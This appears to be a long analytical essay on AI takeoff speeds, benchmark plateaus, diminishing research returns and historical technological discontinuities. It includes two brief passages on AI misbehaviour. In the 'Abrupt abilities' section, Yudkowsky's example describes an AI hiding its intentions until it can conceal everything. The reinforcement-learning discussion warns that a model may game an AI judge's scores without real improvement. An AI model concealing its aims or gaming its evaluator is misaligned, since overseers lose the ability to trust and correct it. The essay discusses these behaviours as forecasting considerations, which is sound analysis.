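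In response to the copying argument from the previous section, AI Impacts argues that new programs seldom cause a jump, because they replace slightly worse programs that also had many copies. For example, a new audio player replaces an older one. Copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger but can't create one. AI Impacts grants that human-level AI would spread very quickly if someone finished it today, but the jump would already have happened in the software.

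Three of the eleven arguments seem harder to dismiss.

In reply to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual intelligence than it seems. It also argues that if larger brains bring outsized gains, AI developers should already be using very large amounts of hardware by the time they approach human level, leaving less room for a late leap in capability.

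Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much the example can prove. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that intelligence arrives in a leap, and a 40% chance that evolution's different aims would have produced the gap even without a leap. The gap is then at most 2.5 times (1/0.4) as likely if intelligence comes in leaps as if it doesn't, so the forecaster's 10% can rise to about 22% at most. Yudkowsky replies that explanations which excuse awkward evidence often deserve low probabilities. If the 40% were 5%, the forecaster's 10% could rise to as much as about 69%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation seemed beforehand. Culture doesn't fully settle the matter either, since an AI could conceivably gain the ability to accumulate knowledge abruptly.

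AI that improves AI would speed up its own progress. AI Impacts notes that this isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look like one from outside. Its main counterargument is that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Neither point limits how fast self-improvement could be. AI Impacts says it would take the argument more seriously if a quantitative model of the loop implied very fast growth.

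If general intelligence rests on one simple idea, researchers might find it in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare. To expect one here, a forecaster needs reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes cites the small size of the genome as evidence for the first claim, but the second has little support so far. The argument is weaker still because deep learning may already be the simple idea. In that case, the jump may have already happened, and mostly scale and refinement remain.

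### Gradual progress can be very fast

Christiano's reasons for expecting continuous progress do little to show how fast it will be. He imagines AI making the whole field of AI research twice as productive, then doubling its productivity again in perhaps six months, and again in three. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. In reality, some bottleneck would stop the acceleration, but progress would be continuous until then.

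His test for a slow takeoff can fail even when progress is smooth. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he supposes that AI can substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table shows his model with human output fixed and AI output growing at different rates.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 100) | Growth in total output over the four years before |
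|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 100 | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 50 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 12.5 | 1.1-fold |

If AI output grows by a factor of three every year, the economy has just about doubled over the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. At a constant factor of four or ten, the economy hasn't doubled over those four years, so Christiano's test counts the takeoff as fast even though AI output has grown steadily. The test therefore measures speed more than smoothness. In the same comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

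*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected much more capable AI within another year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, also notes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. The case for gradual progress is therefore no reason to conclude that AGI is far away.

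### Abrupt abilities from smooth inputs

Yudkowsky's main objection is that smooth growth in technology need not produce smooth growth in what the technology can do. Suppose an AI must get every step of a long task right, its steps fail independently, and each new model makes a tenth as many errors as the last. The chance of completing the task can then jump sharply from one model to the next, even though the error rate falls steadily.

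| Success on each step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 75% |

Anyone who cares only about the 1,000-step task would see no progress for two models and then a sudden ability. Error rates fell steadily throughout, but predicting the jump from them would have required knowing how reliability affects success on that task.

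Gradualists reply, as the last column shows, that customers have tasks of many lengths, which become feasible at different times, so the total value of AI rises more evenly than success on any one task. People can also cover the steps that AI gets wrong. AI Impacts notes that computers already navigate for human drivers, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve this way, from bad to slightly less bad, and to speed up programming well before AI transformed everything. METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks, have since lengthened over a long series of models, which modestly supports his view. Yudkowsky made no prediction that this trend could refute, because he had said he wouldn't be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

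Investment and competition give good grounds for expecting AI's economic value to grow smoothly, but little reason to rule out a sudden jump in abilities that nobody buys in partial form. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that hides its intentions. If it could conceal only 95% of what its actions meant, it would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, but once it was certain of concealing everything, it could act. The AI would also have a motive to hide the partial ability.

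## Why progress on many AI subtasks has slowed

Yudkowsky, Christiano and the other forecasters in the last two sections disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. People who expect a slowdown tend to reason from individual subtasks, because progress on many of them has been slow or has stopped for years at a time.

### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

Hanson collected some of the earliest evidence of this kind. He was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and presented a paper at a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described simple videos in a sentence. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his own area had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others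 with that much experience in the field roughly agreed.

Over the next five years, he asked researchers he met at talks and workshops the same two questions: what share of the distance to human level their subfield had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. The table gives most of the answers. Its last column assumes a constant rate, so 5% in 20 years means 400 years in total, with 380 remaining.

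| Subfield | Researcher and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not stated | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,980 |
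| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Speeding up | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Speeding up | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not stated | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) covers about 15 respondents. Their answers imply that human-level AI will arrive in 2392, if it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Of the nine who described the pace, four said progress was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing. The survey therefore provides evidence that progress had been slow, but hardly any that it was slowing down.

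Hanson's sample is tiny and consists of people he happened to meet. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that he might have met researchers who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress. She was trying to explain why experts who gave a date for human-level AI directly put it only 30 or 40 years away. "Distance to human level" also has no agreed unit, so two people could rate the same progress as 5% and 20%.

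In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question, and the median date from the 107 usable answers was 2056. Much of the difference from Hanson's results seems to come from respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with 20 years in their field, while the 2016 survey asked about progress since each person had started. The median was 2162 among the eight respondents with at least 20 years' experience and 2044 among the 69 with less than ten.

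Veterans and newcomers could be describing the same history. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance to its goal in one decade and 10% in the next, leaving 88%. A veteran who averages over both decades would estimate 147 more years, while a newcomer who saw only the second would estimate 88. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

The answers about language have turned out to be the least accurate. At Cardie's rate, language processing would have reached human level in about 2093. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, said in Seoul in October 2026 that understanding language had turned out to be easy for machines (IT之家, *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*). Analogical reasoning has probably also moved well beyond Mitchell's 5%, since GPT-5 should solve most of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, which test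 a similar skill. The answers about robotics look more accurate. LeCun said in the same speech that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without first training for it.

Hanson asked people to judge a field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit the successes. This was sensible, but it misses progress on a field's problems that comes from outside the field. Language models answer questions without the hand-built stores of facts that many knowledge-representation researchers worked on. Erdil similarly notes that a table of what AI could and couldn't do, published by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2016, had no entry for question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil concludes that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but is a poor guide to tasks it can't yet do.

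### What benchmark records looked like up to 2021

Benchmark scores give a less subjective history of progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that collected published AI results. The records run from 2008 to mid-2021, before ChatGPT was released.

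Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To analyze trends, Ott and colleagues kept the 1,079 curves with at least five record scores over at least a year. Some benchmarks have several curves because researchers score them in several ways. Ott and colleagues then used a neural network to sort the curves into three groups by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share | Example of the shape |
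|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet, recognising objects in photographs |
| Early growth, then flat | 378 | 35% | UCF101, recognising human actions in videos |
| Flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, classifying proteins |

The last two rows together contain 619 curves with a long flat stretch, of which 241 (39%) had jumped by the time the data ended. This percentage isn't the chance that a stalled task will recover, because some of the other 378 had reached their maximum and could not rise, and others may have jumped after 2021.

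Some of the bursts may also be smaller than they look. In their maps of progress, Ott and colleagues measure each new record as a share of the benchmark's total gain. If scores go from 89% to 90% and then to 95%, the second step counts as 83% of all progress, though it is only 5 points. Missing records can also make a steady climb look sudden, and Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers With Code held about a third of all record results. That estimate is rough because it depends on 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365.

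The timing of the bursts suggests that many were real. Progress sped up in image classification in 2013, in three-dimensional vision from 2016 and in image generation from 2017. Gains on language benchmarks were modest until 2018, and many of the largest came in 2018 and 2019. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new records, or no new results at all. Ott and colleagues think methods spread between fields. Researchers applied convolutional networks, developed for images, to language, and later applied transformers, developed for language, to images. A task could therefore stall for years and then improve because of work on something else.

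### Five reasons for a flat curve

Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons why progress on a test stops: the test has reached its ceiling, researchers have lost interest, or the technology has stopped improving. A flat curve alone isn't enough to tell which one applies. Forecasters need to divide the third reason further, because progress would recover differently depending on whether the technology stalled for lack of data, for lack of an easy way to check success, or because the remaining problems are hard.

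Models have nearly solved some tests, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. No new method can raise HumanEval scores much, but a harder test should show further progress immediately. In image recognition, scores on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, flattened while scores on CIFAR-100, which has 100, still had room to rise. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, includes many tasks whose checks reject correct solutions.

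Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Their index depends on how far apart the best and fifth-best models are:

saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ noise)²)

The noise is the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The index is 0.78, which counts as high, when the gap is half the noise, and 0.02 when the gap is twice the noise. The formula doesn't account for how close the models are to a perfect score, so five models stuck at 30% could also count as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that such tests can start to separate models again after a change of method, such as the arrival of models that reason at length. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that models have nearly solved and others on which they are stuck.

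A task can also stall because researchers move elsewhere. If most groups working on word-sense disambiguation (deciding whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river) turn to chatbots, the old record will stand even if it would be easy to beat. Attention is uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% attracted as many papers as all the rest. Progress on a neglected task resumes only when someone returns to it, and the gain can be abrupt because better methods have accumulated in the meantime. This may have happened when DeepMind invested heavily in Go, a game on which few people had worked full-time. Forecasters can check for neglect by counting attempts as well as records, since neglect doesn't explain a stall if many groups keep trying and none beats the record.

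Data shortages affect even language models, which have the most data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* describes an interview in which LeCun said that a typical model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that 20 to 30 trillion tokens are nearly all the public text on the internet. The shortage is worse for robots that fold laundry, since people have never had a reason to publish trillions of records of grips, forces and mistakes. If developers can only collect more recordings, progress should recover gradually, at a rate that depends on how many robots they can put to work. It could recover much faster if simulated laundry proves good enough for training, or if someone finds a method that learns from fewer examples.

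For other tasks, the difficulty is checking success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of attempt more likely. A computer can run a program's tests in a second, so it can score 100,000 attempts in about 28 hours. An expert who needed half an hour to judge a business plan would take 25 working years to score 100,000 of them, and might still be wrong about which would make money. Erdil lists the cost of such reward signals among the factors that determine how hard a task is to automate.

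Recovery in this case depends on a cheaper judge, perhaps another AI model. It could come quickly, because the models and chips already exist. But forecasters should be suspicious of a sudden rise that appears only in the new judge's scores, because the model may have learned to get higher scores from that judge without writing better plans. Having independent experts rate a sample of the plans would help show whether they had improved.

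Finally, progress on a task may slow because researchers have done the easier part and the harder part remains. Peter Norvig, a senior AI researcher at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Driving is a current example. Suppose 95% of journeys need only ordinary driving, and the other 5% include something strange, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. A developer might take ten years to handle the ordinary journeys and another ten to handle the rest, so the rate of progress in the first decade would be a poor predictor of the rate in the second.

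The hard cases also affect usefulness more than they affect the score. A car that fails on one journey in 20 still needs a driver, so solving the last 5% of journeys may be worth more than solving the first 95%. If the hard cases all require one missing ability, such as understanding what other people intend, they may all become solvable at once, but developers will have to solve unrelated cases one at a time.

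Several of these causes can affect the same task, so it is hard to say which matters most. LeCun says language models do well at programming and mathematics because those fields consist of predictable sequences. Other possible explanations are that computers can easily check programs and many mathematical answers, and that people have published large amounts of both. Any of the three could be right, and they lead to different predictions about which task will improve next.

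### Diminishing returns to research

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues count "effective" researchers, adjusting the number for things like pay. For computer chips, the growth they study is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density roughly every two years. They found that this doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By their formula, an industry with today's research productivity and the staff of the early 1970s would need at least 36 years to double density once. They found rising research effort and falling research productivity everywhere they looked.

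A steady trend can therefore hide diminishing returns for as long as research effort keeps growing. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that chip research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it about every ten years. If AI research behaved the same way, a subtask with a fixed number of researchers would improve half as fast after a decade. To keep its original pace, it would need 7.3% more researchers each year. Companies put more people on profitable tasks, so AI as a whole could stay on trend while many neglected subtasks slowed.

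One objection is that Bloom and colleagues make research look less productive by treating steady doubling as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s have made chips more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling will add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it would not be surprising if it took more work than the first. Measured by density added, each researcher achieves far more than in 1971. The objection doesn't undermine the finding for anyone forecasting the next doubling, but whether research has become harder depends on the unit used to measure progress. AI forecasters have the same problem when they choose between benchmark points, time horizons and the ECI.

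The figures for chips are also averages over decades of work on a fairly stable technology. They are a good reason to expect each method to become harder to improve, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a new method makes the next improvements easy again.

### Waiting for a new idea

LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Gary Marcus all think that present methods have limits that larger models and more data won't remove.

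LeCun left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, where he works on "world models", which predict what will happen after a given action so that an AI system can compare actions and plan. He expects to train them on images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text. In a talk covered by Brown University (2026) in April, he said that companies were betting hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". In July he said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals like industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In Seoul in October he said, more mildly, that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, and that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

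LeCun concludes from a calculation about data that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes. The largest language models are trained on about 30 trillion tokens of text, which at three bytes per token is 90 terabytes, about as much data as the child has seen.

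The comparison is weaker than it looks. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, whereas text is already condensed. People blind from birth also reach human intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data. Developers already train many models on images and video as well as text, so an argument against training on text alone doesn't show that those models will level off.

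Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he believes that returns to the current approach are falling and that the main weakness of language models is poor generalisation. They can excel at one task and then fail when the setting changes. He favours a learning mechanism closer to the brain's, a view similar to Byrnes's, though SSI has kept its research secret.

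Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He wants to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. This combination could first appear as an improvement to existing products, so his view gives less reason to expect a sudden jump than Sutskever's does.

Progress can slow and then jump, and the slowdown makes the jump look larger. Suppose the best system starts at 50 on the invented index from the first section and gains 2 points in the first year, but the gain halves each year after that. After five years it is just below 54, and a forecaster who extrapolated the slowdown would predict that AI will never pass 54. If a new method then reaches 70, the jump equals about 8 years of progress at the first year's rate, or about 129 years at the fifth year's rate.

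Spare computing power could add to such a jump. In July 2026, Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI and agreed to supply chips that should increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. He evidently thinks that scale still matters but that developers have been scaling the wrong thing. If he is right, SSI could quickly take its method from small experiments to very large ones, much as in the argument about hardware overhangs.

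Investors are already paying for this kind of search. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion. That is some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that rival methods will struggle to raise money until they beat language models. Early funding should also make a later jump smaller. However, not all of these laboratories are looking for a replacement for language models, and $23 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions that LeCun says depend on those models.

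Recent results, including those from models that exceeded the range of METR's tests in 2026, are hard to reconcile with a general levelling-off. Erdil points to an earlier jump in mathematics, when developers began to let models do much more computation before answering. This was a new idea, but developers applied it to existing language models instead of replacing them. Sutskever could accept this example, since the progress came from something other than larger training runs. The example counts more strongly against the view that language models themselves were close to their limit.

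Anthropic even warns investors that progress might speed up. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #193*, quotes a revised version of the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, which now says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies list many mere possibilities in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

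LeCun's narrower claim has held up better. Success at programming and mathematics does not show that a model can control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in October 2026 he could still say that no car could drive itself everywhere. A robot that learned new chores as quickly as a teenager does would be strong evidence against him if it were controlled by a language model with cameras attached, but strong evidence in his favour if it were controlled by a world model trained mostly on video.

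## How often algorithms and AI tasks have jumped after a plateau

LeCun, Sutskever and Marcus all expect a new idea to get AI past its current limits. The history of other technologies gives a rough sense of how often such breakthroughs happen.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths. (The announcement of the results also gives the number of trends as 37.) The researchers found ten events that each pushed some measure clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

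### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the project began with around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They kept cases with usable data and left out measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished.

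For each new record, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and measured the jump in years, leaving out the progress already expected since the last record. This can greatly reduce the size of a jump after a plateau. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stayed at 600 for a hundred years and then reached 800. The jump would be zero, because 800 is where the old trend would have put it. AI Impacts therefore doesn't count this case, though many people would call it a breakthrough after a long stall.

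The researchers recorded every jump of ten years or more and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of 100 years or more | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
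| Trends with a jump of 100 years or more | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

More than three-quarters of the jumps were not robust, usually because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to make the new record surprising. Large, robust jumps occurred in an average trend at a rate of about one per thousand years, but they accounted for 14% of its total progress.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

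### What the largest jumps had in common

The other nine events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin.

Four of the ten concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, uses aeroplanes to explain why. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes then became faster year by year without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 a plane finally had the range to cross, and it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a ballistic missile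 has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across the ocean, so the first to manage it was bound to beat the record by a huge margin.

Anyone who followed the speed and range of planes or rockets could have predicted these jumps. As in the earlier example, a weak method improved faster than the leading one. Here, though, the new method could not compete until it met a second requirement, and by then it was far ahead.

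In other cases, someone spent far more than before or wanted something unusual. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The Great Eastern never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

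New science helped produce the jumps in nuclear weapons and superconductors. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of material that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

Jumps were most common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, including cost, had none. This fits Christiano's argument that investment smooths out value for money more than performance. However, three trends is a very small sample, and Grace notes that jumps in them would have been hard to detect.

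Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If this pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking, and the pattern has clear exceptions. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

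### Correcting for the choice of trends

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large and robust jump. The researchers had looked for abrupt trends, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied some of the AI Impacts cases, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%.

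A reply from someone involved in the AI Impacts study allows a rough check of that guess. AI Impacts had examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found a large, robust jump in three of them. If the same share holds for his 12 big jumps, about 5 of the 50 technologies made one, or 10%. The true figure could be quite different, because seven cases are very few and Sempere judged most technologies from their Wikipedia entries. Still, correcting for selection seems to lower the rate from about a third of technologies to about a tenth.

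Another commenter objected to the whole exercise because a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost anything look continuous, even a development that may catch most people unprepared. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he had allowed for this. He counted radar as a jump because it improved so quickly, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. The objection is a good reason to consider the size of a jump above the trend separately from the speed of the change in calendar time. The size shows how far wrong an extrapolation can go, while the speed determines how long people have to react.

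A very large jump in AI can look modest when measured in years of progress at the previous rate, because the field was already moving quickly. In a discussion on the same post about whether a secret government project could cause a jump, one commenter estimated that a five-year Manhattan Project for AI would cost about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects were costing about $100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, but spending on the largest training runs was growing so fast that the trend would have covered the gap in slightly under four years.

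### Algorithms outside AI

Computer scientists can measure progress on ordinary algorithms more exactly than progress on AI, because they can prove how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The methods in each family all solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson counted a new method as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

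One of their examples is finding which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. The table gives the approximate number of steps for a list of a million numbers (n = 1,000,000) and the time they take at a billion steps a second.

| Method | Steps grow with | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenander's first, 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander's second, by 1979 | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
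| Shamos's, by 1979 | n log n | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane's, 1982 | n | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

Within about five years, three improvements made the problem a trillion times easier. Progress then stopped for good, because any method has to read every number at least once. A forecaster who extrapolated from 1982 in either direction would have been wrong. The earlier pace could not continue, and the plateau that followed did not mean researchers had run out of ideas.

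Nearly half of the 113 algorithm families have hardly improved. Another 14% have improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose number of steps multiplies with every item added. The median family improved by 15% a year for problems with a million items, and 30% of families improved faster than computer chips did.

Improvements are rare, which these yearly averages don't show. After its first method, a family had 1.44 improvements on average. For a 50-year-old family, that is about one every 35 years. A single millionfold gain, averaged over 40 years, would work out to 41% growth a year, even though the method didn't improve in 39 of those years. Sherry and Thompson describe the improvements as large but infrequent, in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware.

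Improvements have also become less common. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of existing algorithm families, a higher share than in any later decade. Sherry and Thompson can't say why, but some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, the easier ideas may have been used up, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods. These explanations resemble those for flat AI benchmarks in the previous section.

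*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found much smoother progress in programs for logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Some planning programs doubled in speed every year. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

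The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson leave out any change that makes a program, say, 30% faster without altering how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem, so every improvement they count is a jump by definition. Grace measured the performance of whole programs, which improve through many small changes and occasional big ones. Progress also varied widely within her averages. Programs for one kind of logic problem became 5 to 15% faster each year overall, but after two years some individual problems took almost as long as before and others only a tiny fraction of the time.

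Modern AI is more like Grace's programs, since developers keep adjusting every part of a large system. Sherry and Thompson exclude methods that give approximate answers, which rules out most of what neural networks do. Their results are better evidence that a very large gain in efficiency is possible than of how often to expect one in AI.

Forecasters can also easily misread the cause of a jump, as Grace's chess data illustrate. Around the end of 2008, ratings on one well-known list rose sharply after years of steady gains. Its maintainers had just added a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, and had moved some programs to much faster computers at about the same time. Ratings on other lists, which had kept the same hardware, also jumped, but by less, so the new program was a real advance that the faster computers made look bigger.

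### Speech, images, Go and proteins

The usual examples of AI improving suddenly after a plateau are speech recognition, image recognition, the board game Go and protein shape prediction.

| Task and measure | Before | Jump | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: words wrong in recorded phone calls | 23.6% | 16.1% (2011) | 5.9% (2016) |
| Images: ImageNet pictures labelled wrongly | 25.8% (2011) | 16.4% (2012) | 3.6% (2015) |
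| Go: DeepMind's rating of the best program | About 1,900 | About 3,100 (2015) | About 5,200 (2017) |
| Proteins: median score out of 100 on the hardest cases | About 40 (2016) | 58 (2018) and 87 (2020) | Rival teams adopted the method |

**Speech recognition** had one of the longest plateaus. Error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations, had hardly moved for about a decade. Grace notes in her 2013 survey that the speech researcher Roger Moore thought in 2012 that systems were approaching a floor of 20 to 50% errors on conversation. She also cites an extrapolation from Moore's earlier work, which estimated that perfect transcription of news broadcasts would need between 600,000 hours of training recordings (about a century of listening for 16 hours a day) and 10 million hours.

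The plateau in speech recognition was already ending when Moore wrote. In 2011, Microsoft researchers had replaced the part of the system that matches sounds to speech units with a many-layered neural network. Trained on the same 300 hours of recordings, the new system cut the error rate on a Switchboard test from 23.6% to 16.1%. Neural networks for speech were decades old, but faster chips and better training methods had made large ones practical.

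At first, the neural network improved the best score on the test by only one percentage point. An older system, with about 2,000 hours of recordings and extra tuning, had reached an error rate of 17.1%. The neural network's main advantage was that it needed less than a sixth of the data. Over the next five years, as developers gave neural networks more data and computation, errors fell by about 18% a year, until they roughly matched those of professional transcribers. An early sign of this progress had come in 2009, when Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto used a similar network to set a record on a much smaller speech test.

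**Image recognition** had a shorter recorded history. The ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, began in 2010 with a best error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The best rate fell to 25.8% in 2011 and then to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group, won while every other team was still above 25%.

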